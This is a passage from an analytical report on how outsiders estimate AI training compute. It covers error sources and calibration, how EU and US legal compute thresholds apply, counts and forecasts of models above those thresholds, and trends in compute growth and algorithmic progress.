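Only the misunderstood search procedure, which made the estimate about 19 times too high, would affect an estimate of training compute. The actual search took 2.9×10^21 FLOP, so someone who made the same mistake would have estimated about 5×10^22. That error exceeds even the factor of 10 that Epoch AI allows for a Likely estimate. No reasonable range for utilization or chip speed would have covered it, because the estimators misunderstood what the chips were doing.

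Outside estimates are much more accurate when the estimator knows what was run. Patterson and colleagues calculated emissions for several models based on measured power use, then compared their figures with those from two online calculators. One calculator's estimates were 0.53 to 1.64 times their figures, and the other's were 0.91 to 2.42 times.

### Kinds of error

The architecture search is an extreme case of a wrong input. Many input errors are more routine, like the coding mistake that gave Epoch AI the wrong chip prices. Epoch AI also uses a language model to classify the number format in which developers trained their models, and the language model was wrong 4 percent of the time in a test on 192 models. The wrong format can throw off an estimate based on chip time by a factor of two. Sometimes a bad input shows up as a disagreement between two methods, as with GPT-4.5, where the estimate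 based on benchmarks is about a quarter of the one based on chip time.

Estimates that share a source can agree even when they are wrong. The leaked figures for GPT-4 affect several other entries in Epoch AI's list. Inflection said its Inflection-2.5 model used 40 percent of GPT-4's compute, which would be 8.4×10^24 FLOP based on Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4. But Inflection had reported 1.0×10^25 FLOP for its previous, weaker model, so Epoch AI assumed the new one used at least as much. If that assumption and the 40 percent figure are both right, GPT-4 used at least 2.5×10^25 FLOP.

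Inflection may have calculated its 40 percent from the same leaked total, in which case the figure doesn't independently support the leak. Epoch AI's estimate for Claude Opus 4 also starts from the view that Claude 3.5 Sonnet was similar in scale to GPT-4. If the leak is wrong by a factor of two, some of these figures are probably wrong in the same direction, and averaging them won't cancel the error.

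Applying an estimate to the wrong quantity also causes errors, even when the estimate is correct. Newspapers treated the 284 tonnes as the emissions from training one model, but the figure was for a search for a model design, which developers can reuse many times. The search took about 280 times as much compute as training one Evolved Transformer, so this error was even larger than the original one. The claim that GPT-5 used less compute than GPT-4.5 could be misread in a similar way. It covers only the final training runs, while OpenAI's projected spending on all research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, according to Epoch AI.

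Missing models distort totals and records even if every listed figure is right. To find large models, Epoch AI checks recent releases from leading developers, benchmark rankings and the most-downloaded open models. It can't find a model that a developer keeps for internal use and never mentions. Smaller models can be missing too. Epoch AI warns that its projections of how many models exceed a given compute threshold will probably be too low as the threshold falls further behind the frontier.

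### Are the intervals calibrated?

A set of 90 percent intervals is calibrated if about nine in ten contain the true value. The Confident grade passes a rough test on older models. Patterson and colleagues published measured chip speeds for GPT-3 and five Google projects run between 2018 and 2020. An outsider who knew the chips and training times, and assumed the chips ran at 40 percent of their peak speed, would have estimated each project's compute at between 0.74 and 2.0 times the true figure. The GPT-3 estimate would have been the furthest off, at twice the true figure, because its chips ran at only 20 percent of their peak speed.

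Estimates from benchmark scores need a wider interval. In Epoch AI's check on open models, five of the seven estimates were within a factor of 3 and all seven were within a factor of 10, so Likely would be a reasonable grade for them. The check is weak evidence of accuracy on closed models, whose developers may be more efficient, and it can't test the Speculative grade.

Almost no estimates for closed models can be checked against disclosed figures. Claude 3.5 Sonnet comes closest to a test, but Amodei described its cost only loosely. Even ten disclosures would be too few to establish that the intervals cover 90 percent of cases. All ten would fall inside their intervals 35 percent of the time if the intervals covered 90 percent of cases, and 11 percent of the time if they covered only 80 percent. Developers would have to disclose the compute of 29 models, all inside their intervals, before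 a statistician could conclude at the usual 5 percent level that the intervals cover at least 90 percent.

The Speculative grade's interval is probably too wide for most well-known language models. Epoch AI has only three widths to choose from, so it has to assign a factor of 31 to an estimate that is uncertain by a factor of 12. Physical limits also often rule out much of the upper half of the interval, as they do for GPT-4 if the reported hardware is right.

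Epoch AI's intervals for chips and developers' fleets are more likely to be too narrow. They come from simulations, as Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* explains. A simulation varies the inputs within ranges the researchers chose, but it doesn't allow for mistakes in their assumptions about how the inputs are related. The 2019 estimate would have had the same problem, because varying the power draw or the hours per step by a few tens of percent would not have revealed that Google was training smaller models.

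Future disclosures may not be a fair sample either. A few weeks after DeepSeek's low reported cost drew attention to what American developers spend, Anthropic corrected a claim that made its model look several times more expensive than it was. A developer has less reason to contact a writer who underestimates its costs, so underestimates are more likely to go uncorrected.

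## Counting models above legal compute thresholds

Several laws impose extra duties on developers whose models took more than a set amount of compute to train. An error of a factor of two in a compute estimate would barely show on a chart of compute over time, but it can change whether a model appears to fall under the law.

### The thresholds

Under Article 51 of the European Union's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities", and therefore poses systemic risk, if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The company that puts the model on the market (the "provider") must then evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure.

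A provider can contest the presumption by arguing that its model isn't among the most advanced. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) put the burden of proof on the provider, which has to comply with the rules while the Commission considers the argument. The Commission will take into account how far the model is above the threshold. It can also designate a model below the threshold. The Commission says that autonomy or the use of tools can be decisive for the models behind AI agents.

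The guidelines add a lower threshold for deciding whether a model is general-purpose. The European Commission generally treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate text, speech, images or video. A model that only transcribes speech doesn't qualify, even at 10^24 FLOP, because it can do only one kind of task.

American states have set a higher threshold. California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue have the heaviest duties. New York's legislature passed the first version of its RAISE Act in June 2025. That version covered models that exceeded both 10^26 operations and $100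 million in compute cost, as well as models distilled from them if the distillation cost more than $5 million. Later amendments brought the Act closer to California's law.

Some well-known models may exceed the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP but not California's threshold of 10^26. Epoch AI's median estimate for GPT-5, for example, is about 5×10^25 FLOP, five times the European threshold and half of California's.

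### How providers calculate their totals

Outsiders can usually estimate only the compute of the final run, but the European Commission expects providers to count nearly all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities. This includes pretraining, fine-tuning, and generating private synthetic data. If a provider merges several models, it has to include the compute used to train each of them. Erben and colleagues had recommended counting only the model with the most training compute. In their example of ten merged models trained with 10^25 FLOP each, the total would be 10^26 FLOP under the Commission's rule and 10^25 FLOP under their recommendation.

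Providers can leave out:

- safety tests and other evaluations
- research experiments that helped only by teaching the staff something
- the training of a teacher model used in distillation
- the training of auxiliary models, such as those that score answers during reinforcement learning
- recomputation to save memory

The rule leaves out the compute used to train the teacher but not the compute used to run it, which limits the loophole. Counting the compute used to run the teacher would probably raise the total for the illustrative student model discussed earlier from 6×10^24 to 2.6×10^25 FLOP, well above the threshold.

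Providers can calculate their total compute from chips and training time or from the model's size and data, using the same formulas as outsiders. All operations count equally, whatever their number format. The error in the provider's estimate only has to be, in its best judgement, no more than 30 percent of the figure it reports. For a model that actually took 1.2×10^25 FLOP, any estimate from 9.3×10^24 to 1.7×10^25 would be acceptable. Two honest providers with identical models could therefore report totals on different sides of the threshold.

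One of the Commission's own worked examples shows how much an assumption can matter near a threshold. An image generator took 200,000 hours on A100 chips to train, and the Commission assumed 50 percent utilization:

200,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 300×10^12 FLOP/s × 0.5 = 1.1×10^23 FLOP

This estimate is just above the threshold for a general-purpose model. At 35 percent utilization, the total would be 7.6×10^22 FLOP, just below the threshold. Outsiders can't look up the actual utilization, which is in the provider's own records.

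Providers also have to estimate training compute before the main pretraining run starts. If they expect to pass 10^25 FLOP, they have two weeks to notify the Commission. The notification includes the estimated compute, to two significant figures, and the method used to estimate it. Regulators can therefore learn of a model months before anyone outside the company sees it.

### Modified models

Many companies adapt models that others have trained, so the European Commission had to decide when an adapted model counts as new. A model adapted by its original provider never counts as new, because the Commission treats everything the provider does to a model after its main pretraining run starts as part of that model's lifecycle.

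A company that modifies another company's model becomes the provider of the modified model if the modification takes more than a third of the original model's training compute. For Llama 3.1 405B, which took 3.8×10^25 FLOP to train, a third is about 1.3×10^25 FLOP. If the company doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it, it uses a third of the legal threshold instead, which is about 3.3×10^24 FLOP for a model with systemic risk. So when the training compute of a large closed model is secret, a company that modifies the model can become a provider after less additional training.

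The one-third rule leaves a small gap. Suppose a company takes a model trained with 9×10^24 FLOP and adds 2×10^24 FLOP. The total of 1.1×10^25 FLOP is above the threshold, but the company doesn't become the provider because it added less than a third of the original compute. The original provider's model is still below the threshold. This can happen only if the original model took at least 7.5×10^24 FLOP, and the Commission could close the gap in a particular case because the rule is only indicative. The Commission expects that few current modifications are large enough to meet the one-third test.

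### Developments in 2026

The European Commission's *Article 51*, which incorporates the amendments in force on 27 July 2026, still sets the European threshold at 10^25 FLOP. It requires the Commission to amend the threshold when technical progress makes that necessary.

LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reports that an internal note listed a review of the AI Act's compute threshold among the Commission's priorities for the year. In April, Bertuzzi wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) that experts and EU governments had urged an update but the Commission hadn't committed to one.

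The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that the Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August. One set concerned safety and security. The Commission didn't name the recipients, though one of its vice-presidents reportedly confirmed that they included developers of some of the most advanced models.

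An official list of covered models would settle many arguments about the count. The Act requires the Commission to publish one and keep it up to date, subject to the protection of trade secrets (myctrl.tools, *Article 52.6*), but the Commission does not appear to have published it yet.

### Epoch AI's count

The best public substitute is Epoch AI's list of models at or above 10^25 FLOP. To find candidates, its researchers reviewed every recent release from seven companies with enough chips to train at that scale: Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia and ByteDance. They looked more briefly at other developers.

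They then searched benchmark results and leaderboards for models that matched or beat the weakest of three models above the threshold: the original GPT-4, Inflection-2 and Gemini Ultra. For Chinese models, they used Chinese leaderboards and a lower bar, checking any model that beat those known to be just under 10^25 FLOP. They also checked the most-downloaded open models. This search can miss a large model that performs badly, but such a model would have little commercial value and its developer might never release it.

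For each candidate, the researchers estimated training compute with whichever method the evidence allowed. They found 33 models at or above the threshold:

| Basis for including the model | Number |
|---|---|
| Figure labelled "High-precision" | 9 |
| Figure labelled "Low-precision" | 14 |
| Figure labelled "Speculative" | 2 |
| No figure | 8 |

They identified another 22 models that they believe are below the threshold but can't confidently rule out as being above it. Some have an estimate whose uncertainty range includes 10^25 FLOP. For others, such as the video generators Kling and Seedance, there is too little information to calculate anything.

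The eight models without a figure are GPT-4.1, o1, o3, Gemini 2.0 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Sora, Veo 2 and Veo 3. Benchmark imputation doesn't work for reasoning models or video generators, so Epoch AI used each model's performance and its developer's resources to infer that it was above the threshold. GPT-4.1, for example, is on the list because Epoch AI judged that it outperformed GPT-4.5 and OpenAI had more hardware by then.

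That argument is weak on its own, because a later model can outperform an earlier one while using less compute. The case that o1 exceeds the threshold is stronger, since its total includes the compute used to train its base model. But that base model is probably GPT-4o, whose compute figure is imputed, so if GPT-4o is below the threshold, o1 may be too.

Epoch AI also applies its counting rule unevenly. It says it doesn't separately count releases built on the same large model, but it includes both GPT-4o and o1. If the two do share a base, the Commission would probably regard them as two stages of one model. The Act's threshold covers only models above 10^25 FLOP, while Epoch AI also includes models at exactly that figure. Inflection reported 1.0×10^25 FLOP for Inflection-2, so its actual compute could be above or below the threshold, depending on how the company rounded.

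The list largely stops in mid-2025, and no later count of similar quality seems to exist. It leaves out Grok 4 and GPT-5, although Epoch AI's own later estimates put both above the threshold. The true number by late 2026 is probably several dozen higher than 33, but this is a judgement based on forecasts and the industry's growth. Nobody outside the Commission and the developers has the names of all the models above the threshold.

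### Adding up probabilities

Counting every model with an estimate above the line treats a model at 1.1×10^25 FLOP as if it were as certain as one at 4.6×10^26. It is more accurate to give each model a probability of being above the threshold and add the probabilities up. If the error follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the probability is:

probability = Φ(1.645 × log(estimate ÷ threshold) ÷ log(F))

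F is the factor by which the 90 percent interval extends in either direction, and Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. For a model estimated at 1.5×10^25 FLOP with a factor of 3, the expression in brackets is 0.61, and the probability is 73 percent. The table adds three more illustrative models:

| Model | Estimate | Interval factor | Probability of exceeding 10^25 FLOP |
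|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.5×10^25 FLOP | 3 | 73 percent |
| B | 8×10^24 FLOP | 3 | 37 percent |
| C | 6×10^24 FLOP | 10 | 36 percent |
| D | 4×10^25 FLOP | 10 | 84 percent |
| Expected number | | | 2.3 |

A simple count gives two models above the threshold, A and D. The expected number is 2.3, because B and C each have a better than one-in-three chance of exceeding it. If the errors are independent, the chance that exactly two of the four exceed the threshold is only 41 percent, the same as the chance that three or four do.

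The same method can be applied to Epoch AI's list by assuming that "High-precision" means a factor of 3, "Low-precision" a factor of 10 and "Speculative" a factor of 31. Epoch AI doesn't define the labels this way, and for some models the evidence is better than their label suggests. On these assumptions, the 25 models with figures have probabilities of exceeding the threshold that add up to about 19, so around six of them would really be below it. Many of the 25 have estimates close to the threshold, including six between 1.0×10^25 and 1.2×10^25 FLOP.

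If the eight models without figures each have an 85 percent chance of being above the threshold, they add about seven to the expected count, bringing it to 26. The 22 models that Epoch AI couldn't rule out would then need an average chance of about a third to bring the count back to 33. The count of 33 may therefore be about right even if several of the models on the list don't belong there.

Errors shared across estimates don't change the expected number of models above the threshold, but they make the actual number harder to predict. Epoch AI seems to have estimated the compute of seven of the 25 models from benchmark scores alone. If this method doubles the estimates for closed models, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro, each estimated at 1.6×10^25 FLOP, would both fall below the threshold.

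### Forecasts of the count

Two studies from spring 2025 forecast how many models will pass each threshold. Epoch AI first estimated the compute of each year's largest training run by multiplying projected hardware spending by performance per dollar and by the length of the run. It then assumed that the compute of other models would be distributed below that maximum as it was for models released between 2010 and 2024, and drew as many models from this distribution as it expected developers to release.

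In the median scenario, spending on the largest cluster grows about threefold a year and reaches $200 billion in 2030, while the number of notable models released each year grows by 18 percent. This gives about 30 models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 and 235 by the start of 2030. A conservative scenario, in which spending stalls at $30 billion, gives 61 models by the start of 2030, and an aggressive scenario with a $1 trillion cluster gives 528. The median scenario originally had a $300 billion cluster, but the researchers reduced it after calculating that all the training runs together would need an unrealistic amount of power.

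Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, started instead from the total compute available for AI, which they assumed grows about 4.1-fold a year. That rate is a weighted average of a detailed forecast of 3.4 and a historical rate of 6.3, with three times as much weight on the forecast. They assigned 40 percent of the total to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30 percent in 2027 and 2028. They assumed that the largest model each year took between 5 and 50 percent of this training compute, and that smaller models shared the rest in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023.

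The table compares the two studies' medians, with Kumar and Manning's 90 percent intervals in brackets:

| End of year | Above 10^25, Kumar and Manning | Above 10^26, Kumar and Manning | Above 10^26, Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32 to 64) | 7 (3 to 11) | 10 |
| 2026 | 77 (51 to 119) | 24 (12 to 38) | about 30 |
| 2027 | 117 (76 to 201) | 47 (27 to 81) | 80 |
| 2028 | 165 (103 to 306) | 81 (45 to 148) | not given |
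| 2029 | not given | not given | 235 |

The studies roughly agree for 2026, but by the end of 2027 Epoch AI's median is 1.7 times the other study's. Both studies extrapolate from Epoch AI's database of notable models, so their agreement for 2026 is weaker evidence than it would be from independent data. The database also leaves out many smaller models, which biases both forecasts downwards. In 2025, Epoch AI knew of at least 324 models that were probably above 10^23 FLOP, of which only 156 were notable.

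Kumar and Manning tested their method on 2020 to 2023, and every actual count fell within their 90 percent intervals. But they had fitted the method to data that included those years, and some of the intervals were wide. For models above 10^24 FLOP in 2023, the interval was 13 to 44 and the actual count was 19. Their figure for 2024 is a slightly better test. They estimated 23 models above 10^25 FLOP, and Epoch AI had found 24, but they had set the size of that year's largest model to match GPT-4o.

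Developers now disclose too little to test the forecasts of how many models would exceed 10^26 FLOP by the end of 2025. The best-known candidates are Grok 3, Grok 4, Claude Opus 4 and, judging by its hardware, GPT-4.5. A count of four would be within Kumar and Manning's interval but well below Epoch AI's median of 10. Developers may have trained fewer large models than expected, or outsiders may have failed to recognise some of them.

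The forecasts also don't give the number of models that the law will cover. Kumar and Manning point out that the EU won't regulate a model offered only in China, for example, and that some developers may keep a model off the European market to avoid the rules. But companies that modify a covered model may become providers too, and neither study counts modified versions separately. Models on the market before 2 August 2025 also have until August 2027 to comply.

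### Thresholds relative to the largest run

Both studies conclude that any fixed threshold will cover more models every year. Kumar and Manning also tested thresholds that move with the frontier. A threshold set to include every new model within one order of magnitude of the largest so far would cover a median of 14 to 16 models a year from 2025 to 2028, with no upward trend. Within half an order of magnitude, the median would be six to eight.

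The number stays stable because of how developers have divided their compute. Models a tenth the size of the largest have together received about a tenth as much compute, so there are roughly as many of them. Each order of magnitude below the frontier therefore contains a similar number of models, wherever the frontier is. The uncertainty is still large, with a 90 percent interval of 7 to 35 models for 2028.

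A threshold that moves with the largest training run would be harder to apply than a fixed one. A developer can calculate its own compute but not that of a competitor's secret run, so it wouldn't know whether its model met the threshold. Regulators would have to learn the size of the largest run and publish a figure based on it, which would reveal something about that run.

### Can outsiders check compliance?

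Outside estimates like those in Epoch AI's list are rarely good enough to identify developers that failed to notify the Commission. To be 95 percent sure that a model exceeds the threshold, an outsider needs an estimate above it by the whole interval factor. That means 3×10^25 FLOP for a factor of 3, 10^26 for a factor of 10 and 3.1×10^26 for a factor of 31. With the factors assumed above, only four of the 25 models with compute figures qualify: Llama 3.1 405B, Llama 4 Behemoth, Grok 2 and Grok 3. The figure for Behemoth is preliminary, and the one for Grok 2 only just reaches the required level.

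The legal total also includes compute that outsiders can't see, such as that used to generate private synthetic data. This could put a model with a final run of 8×10^24 FLOP above the 10^25 threshold. Outsiders can also wrongly claim that a model is above a threshold. After Ethan Mollick described Claude 3.7 Sonnet as a 10^26 FLOP model, Anthropic told him that it was not.

Outsiders have nothing to compare their estimates with, however accurate, because providers notify the European Commission privately. The Commission says its AI Office has been receiving information from providers and discussing compliance with them since 2025. A provider with no publicly known notification may have notified on time or persuaded the Commission that its model poses no systemic risk.

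Outsiders can check compliance with duties that produce a public document, such as the Act's requirement that providers publish summaries of their training data. *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), by AIAL, a research group in Ireland, found 39 summaries and identified 20 models that appeared to lack one. Later that month, according to Mondaq, the AI Office sent formal requests to more than 30 companies that had neither published detailed summaries nor taken part in its informal talks.

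Compute estimates by outsiders can still help regulators decide which models to investigate. The AI Office can demand documents from a provider and, if they aren't sufficient, evaluate the model. If outsiders estimate that a model used 5×10^25 FLOP and its provider never notified the Commission, the AI Office would have good reason to ask for the provider's records.

### Criticisms of compute thresholds

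The most common criticism of these thresholds is that compute is a poor measure of what a model can do. The European Commission calls it an "imperfect proxy". Better methods also reduce the compute needed to reach a given capability, by a factor of 1.8 to 5.3 a year according to estimates cited by Epoch AI. After three years, a capability that once took 10^25 FLOP would take 1.7×10^24 FLOP at the slow rate and 6.7×10^22 FLOP at the fast one. Reasoning models also get some of their ability from compute they use when answering, which training thresholds do not cover.

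Defenders, including Kumar and Manning, reply that a threshold only has to identify the models that deserve a closer look. Kumar and Manning also note that compute is easier to quantify than other inputs to AI development. Its main practical advantage is that a provider knows roughly how much it will use before training starts, while benchmark scores require a model to test. Other parts of the Act also correct some misclassifications, since a provider can contest the presumption and the Commission can designate a capable model below the threshold.

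Designation is a weaker safeguard than notification, however, because the Commission first has to find out that a small but dangerous model exists, and the provider has no duty to report compute below the threshold.

Critics also complain that the threshold will cover too many models. Kumar and Manning's median forecast is that the number of models above 10^25 FLOP will grow sevenfold between the end of 2024 and the end of 2028. Regulators could hire more staff, lighten the duties for less risky models, or raise the threshold. A 10^26 FLOP threshold would cover only two of the 25 models with compute figures on Epoch AI's list, Grok 3 and Claude Opus 4.

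But GPT-5 would probably fall below a 10^26 threshold, although it outperformed GPT-4.5 on many useful tasks. If regulators raise the threshold to keep the number of models manageable, they will miss more of the efficient ones, and if they lower it to catch those, it will cover hundreds of models that are no longer remarkable. No single compute figure can solve both problems. The better remedy is to keep a threshold that is easy to calculate and rely more on capability tests to decide which models above it need close supervision.

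## How forecasts use compute estimates

Forecasters use compute estimates to predict what AI systems will be able to do in a few years. A simple version of their argument has three premises:

- Training compute for frontier models has grown about fivefold a year.
- Developers will have enough money, chips and power to continue at that pace until some future date.
- More compute makes models more capable.

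If all three hold, a forecaster can extend the compute trend and predict how capable models will be at a given amount of compute. Epoch AI's projections of how many models will pass legal compute thresholds depend on the first two.

### How fast training compute has grown

Epoch AI's 90 percent interval for the growth rate is four to six times a year, and the difference compounds. Over three years, compute grows 64-fold at the low end and 216-fold at the high end.

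Using data up to May 2024, Epoch AI fitted the trend to several groups of models:

| Models | Growth per year | 90 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| All notable models since 2010 | 4.1 | 3.7 to 4.6 |
| Ten largest at any time since 2010 | 5.3 | 4.9 to 5.7 |
| Ten largest, after a slowdown around 2018 | 4.2 | 3.6 to 4.9 |
| Ten largest language models since mid-2020 | 5.0 | 3.1 to 7.3 |
| OpenAI's largest models since August 2017 | 5 | 3 to 10 |

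The 4.2 in the third row leaves out two versions of the Go program AlphaGo, which used an unusual amount of compute for their time. Including them lowers the figure to 3.3.

To check its growth rates, Epoch AI projected training compute forward from GPT-3. Growth of four to five times a year gives 1×10^25 to 3×10^25 FLOP by GPT-4's release date, a range that includes the estimate for GPT-4. But those rates were fitted to data that included GPT-4. With only the data available in June 2020, Epoch AI would have found growth of 3.2 times a year for notable models and 6.9 times a year for the largest ones. Extended to December 2023, those rates give about 2×10^25 to 3×10^26 FLOP.

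### How errors in the estimates affect the trend

The simplest way to measure growth is to compare two models:

growth per year = (later compute ÷ earlier compute)^(1 ÷ years between them)

Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4, released in March 2023, took 2.1×10^25 FLOP. Grok 4, released 28 months later, took about 5×10^26, or 24 times as much, which implies growth of 3.9 times a year. If the Grok 4 figure is wrong by a factor of 3, the true rate could be as low as 2.4 or as high as 6.2. If the GPT-4 figure is also wrong by a factor of 3, in the opposite direction, the range is 1.5 to 10. These ranges are wide partly because the interval is short. Over ten years, an error of a factor of 3 in one of the figures would change the annual rate by only 12 percent.

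Errors in individual estimates affect a growth rate less when it is fitted to many models, because independent errors mostly cancel. Suppose developers release 30 models at even intervals over five years, training compute actually grows fivefold a year, and each estimate has a 90 percent interval of a factor of 3. The fitted growth rate would then usually be between 4.4 and 5.7 times a year. Even if each estimate's interval were a factor of 10, the fitted rate would usually be between 3.8 and 6.6 times a year.

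Errors that the estimates share don't cancel, and neither do the effects of missing data. Missing data affected Epoch AI's breakdown of the growth in training compute since 2018. The number of chips in a run had grown 1.69-fold a year, the speed of each chip 1.41-fold and training time 1.53-fold. Their product is 3.6, but the direct estimate of compute growth was 4.2-fold a year. The three trends came from slightly different sets of models, because developers disclosed different details about each model. For the models with all three figures, the product grew 4.3-fold a year.

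The gap in the data is now much larger. Epoch AI acknowledged in May 2026 that it had limited data on closed frontier models after early 2025. Few of these newer models enter the fit, so a trend fitted to the years since 2020 can stay at fivefold a year even if growth has recently changed. The online guesses for Claude Mythos, 5×10^26 to 10^27 FLOP in April 2026, would mean growth of only 2.8 to 3.5 times a year since GPT-4. Fivefold annual growth from GPT-4 would have reached 3×10^27 FLOP. Either growth has slowed, or the guesses are too low, or some developer has done a larger run that outsiders don't know about.

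Missing large runs make the fitted rate too low, while figures imputed from benchmark scores may make it too high because they count gains from better methods as extra compute. Nobody knows which effect is larger.

### Money, chips and power

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard updated on 5 November 2026, reports that training costs have risen 3.5-fold a year and that, since 2023, a dollar spent on AI chips has bought 49 percent more performance each year. Multiplying the two growth rates gives a 5.2-fold annual increase in training compute. Epoch AI expects the main trends to continue through 2030.

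If Grok 4 cost $500 million to train in July 2025 and costs grew 3.5-fold a year, a frontier run would cost about $21 billion by July 2028. At the slower 2.4-fold rate that Cottier and colleagues found for the years since 2016, it would cost about $7 billion.

Chip supply is growing more slowly than training compute. The total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter rises 2.5-fold a year. The computing power of the largest single site doubles every seven months, or rises about 3.3-fold a year. On its dashboard, Epoch AI estimates Colossus 2 at 1.5 million H100 equivalents (H100e), more than the 1.11 million implied by the chips in SpaceX's filings. It expects Meta's Hyperion site to reach 3.7 million by January 2028. Growth from 1.5 to 3.7 million in that time would be only about 2.2-fold a year, though a developer could link several sites for one training run.

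Frontier developers' compute can grow faster than the world's supply for a while if they take a larger share of it. Epoch AI gives an example in which OpenAI and Anthropic together have 20 percent of the world's AI compute and quadruple their own each year, while the world total triples. Their share doubles in about two and a half years and reaches 80 percent within five. After that, their compute can grow only as fast as the world total.

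At that point, keeping up fourfold growth would require the industry to more than double its capital spending every year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch AI thinks this would be feasible only if AI dramatically accelerated economic growth. Financing is already getting tighter. In June 2026, Epoch AI found that capital spending at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on track to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter.

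Electricity looks like a less immediate obstacle. Developers can build gigawatt-scale data centres in about two years, and OpenAI expects its capacity to grow from 1.9 GW at the end of 2025 to at least 10 GW in 2027. Slower growth wouldn't stop progress, because even constant spending adds chips every year and newer chips are faster.

### The AI 2027 compute forecast

*Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025) contains one of the most detailed forecasts of chip supply. It is a supplement to AI 2027, a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research during 2027. In April 2025, Dean predicted that the world's AI compute would grow tenfold, from 10 million H100 equivalents to 100 million by December 2027. This is growth of about 2.25 times a year, made up of a factor of 1.35 from better chips multiplied by 1.65 from higher production. Dean expected packaging and high-bandwidth memory to limit production.

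The table compares Dean's figures for the end of 2025 with Epoch AI's later estimates. Dean's figure for each owner is its estimated chip stock at the end of 2024 plus the chips Dean expected it to acquire in 2025.

| AI compute at the end of 2025 | Dean's forecast | Later estimate |
|---|---|---|
| World | 18 million H100e | 20 million sold, about 16 million working |
| Microsoft | 3.5 million | just under 3.5 million |
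| Google | 4.0 million | about 5 million |
| Meta | 2.7 million | 2.25 million |
| xAI | 1.5 million | about 0.64 million |

The estimate of the world total was very close, and the forecast for 2027 still looks reasonable. Epoch AI's figures imply that companies bought between 10 and 13 million H100 equivalents in 2025. If purchases keep growing 2.5-fold a year, the total sold will reach 107 to 137 million by the end of 2027. If installation takes three months, about 86 to 108 million of those would be working by then.

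Dean forecast that at the end of 2027, OpenAI (standing in for whichever company leads) would use 20 percent of the world's AI compute, Google's frontier work 16 percent, xAI 12 percent, Anthropic 11 percent and Meta's frontier work 6 percent. Chinese frontier development would use another 12 percent. OpenAI is roughly on course, as it had 10 to 15 percent of working compute at the end of 2025. The order of xAI and Anthropic now looks wrong, since xAI had about half as much compute as Anthropic then and has since rented all of Colossus 1 to Anthropic.

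The projected training runs seem much too large. Dean projected that the leading company would finish a run of 10^27 FLOP in May 2025 and one of 4×10^27 FLOP in February 2026. Grok 4, the largest known run of 2025, used about half as much compute as the first projected run, and the highest online guess for Claude Mythos is about a quarter of the second. Dean assumed that the company would spend 40 percent of its compute on training runs and only 4 to 6 percent on research experiments until 2027. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI's final training runs used about a tenth of its R&D compute in 2024, which leaves far more for experiments and other work. Dean was more cautious about this part of the forecast and called it a "best guess". The comparison suggests that forecasters can predict the supply of chips better than how a company will use them.

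### The limit on run length

Longer training runs have supplied about a third of the growth in compute since 2018, and Epoch AI argues that this source will soon run out. Beyond a certain length, a developer does better to start later with better chips and methods. In a simple model of this choice:

longest worthwhile run in years = 1 ÷ (ln a + ln h)

Here, a is the annual improvement in algorithmic efficiency and h is the annual improvement in chip performance per dollar. Epoch AI uses 3 for a and 1.35 for h, which gives 0.72 years, or 8.6 months. At those rates, starting a month later makes each chip-hour about 12 percent more productive. In a run longer than 8.6 months, the lost month is less than 12 percent of the run, so waiting is better.

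Training time has been growing 1.4-fold a year. If that trend continues, frontier runs will reach the limit in May 2027, with a 90 percent interval from August 2025 to September 2029. If training time then stopped growing and nothing else changed, growth in training compute would slow from 5-fold to about 3.6-fold a year. Over three years, compute would grow 46-fold instead of 125-fold.

Developers could make up the difference by building clusters faster or spreading a run across more of them. Rising budgets would also be a reason to wait, but Epoch AI leaves them out because a developer can add newly bought chips to a run that has already started. The date also depends heavily on algorithmic progress. If efficiency improves twofold a year, the limit is 12 months, and if it improves sixfold, the limit is less than six months.

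### Estimating algorithmic progress

Researchers can't measure algorithmic progress directly, so they infer it from capability and compute together. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, by Ho and colleagues, uses this equation:

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

The capability score combines results from 38 benchmarks, k measures how much extra compute helps, and b measures the quality of the developer's methods and data. The researchers estimated k from three generations of Meta's Llama models, because models within a generation share a training recipe and differ mainly in scale. They then worked out b for other models and found that it rose by 0.297 a year at the frontier. With an average k of 0.168, the compute needed for a given capability falls by this factor each year:

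e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168) = about 6

The range is 1 to 50, mostly because k is so uncertain. The original Llama and Llama 2 models give central estimates of 5 and 4, but Llama 3.1 gives 20. The researchers don't know why the Llama 3.1 estimate is higher, and they trust it less.

Underestimating compute growth leads to overestimating algorithmic progress, and vice versa. Frontier capability has risen by about 0.55 points a year, which at a k of 0.168 corresponds to a 26-fold annual increase in compute. If compute actually grew fivefold a year, better methods must account for the remaining factor of 5.3. If it grew only 2.4-fold, the low end of the range from GPT-4 to Grok 4, the remaining factor is 11. If it grew 6.2-fold, the remaining factor is 4.3.

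This error cancels out in a forecast that extends both trends, because their product is still 26. It matters when a forecaster expects compute growth to slow while methods keep improving. A forecaster who attributes too much past progress to compute will then predict too sharp a slowdown in progress.

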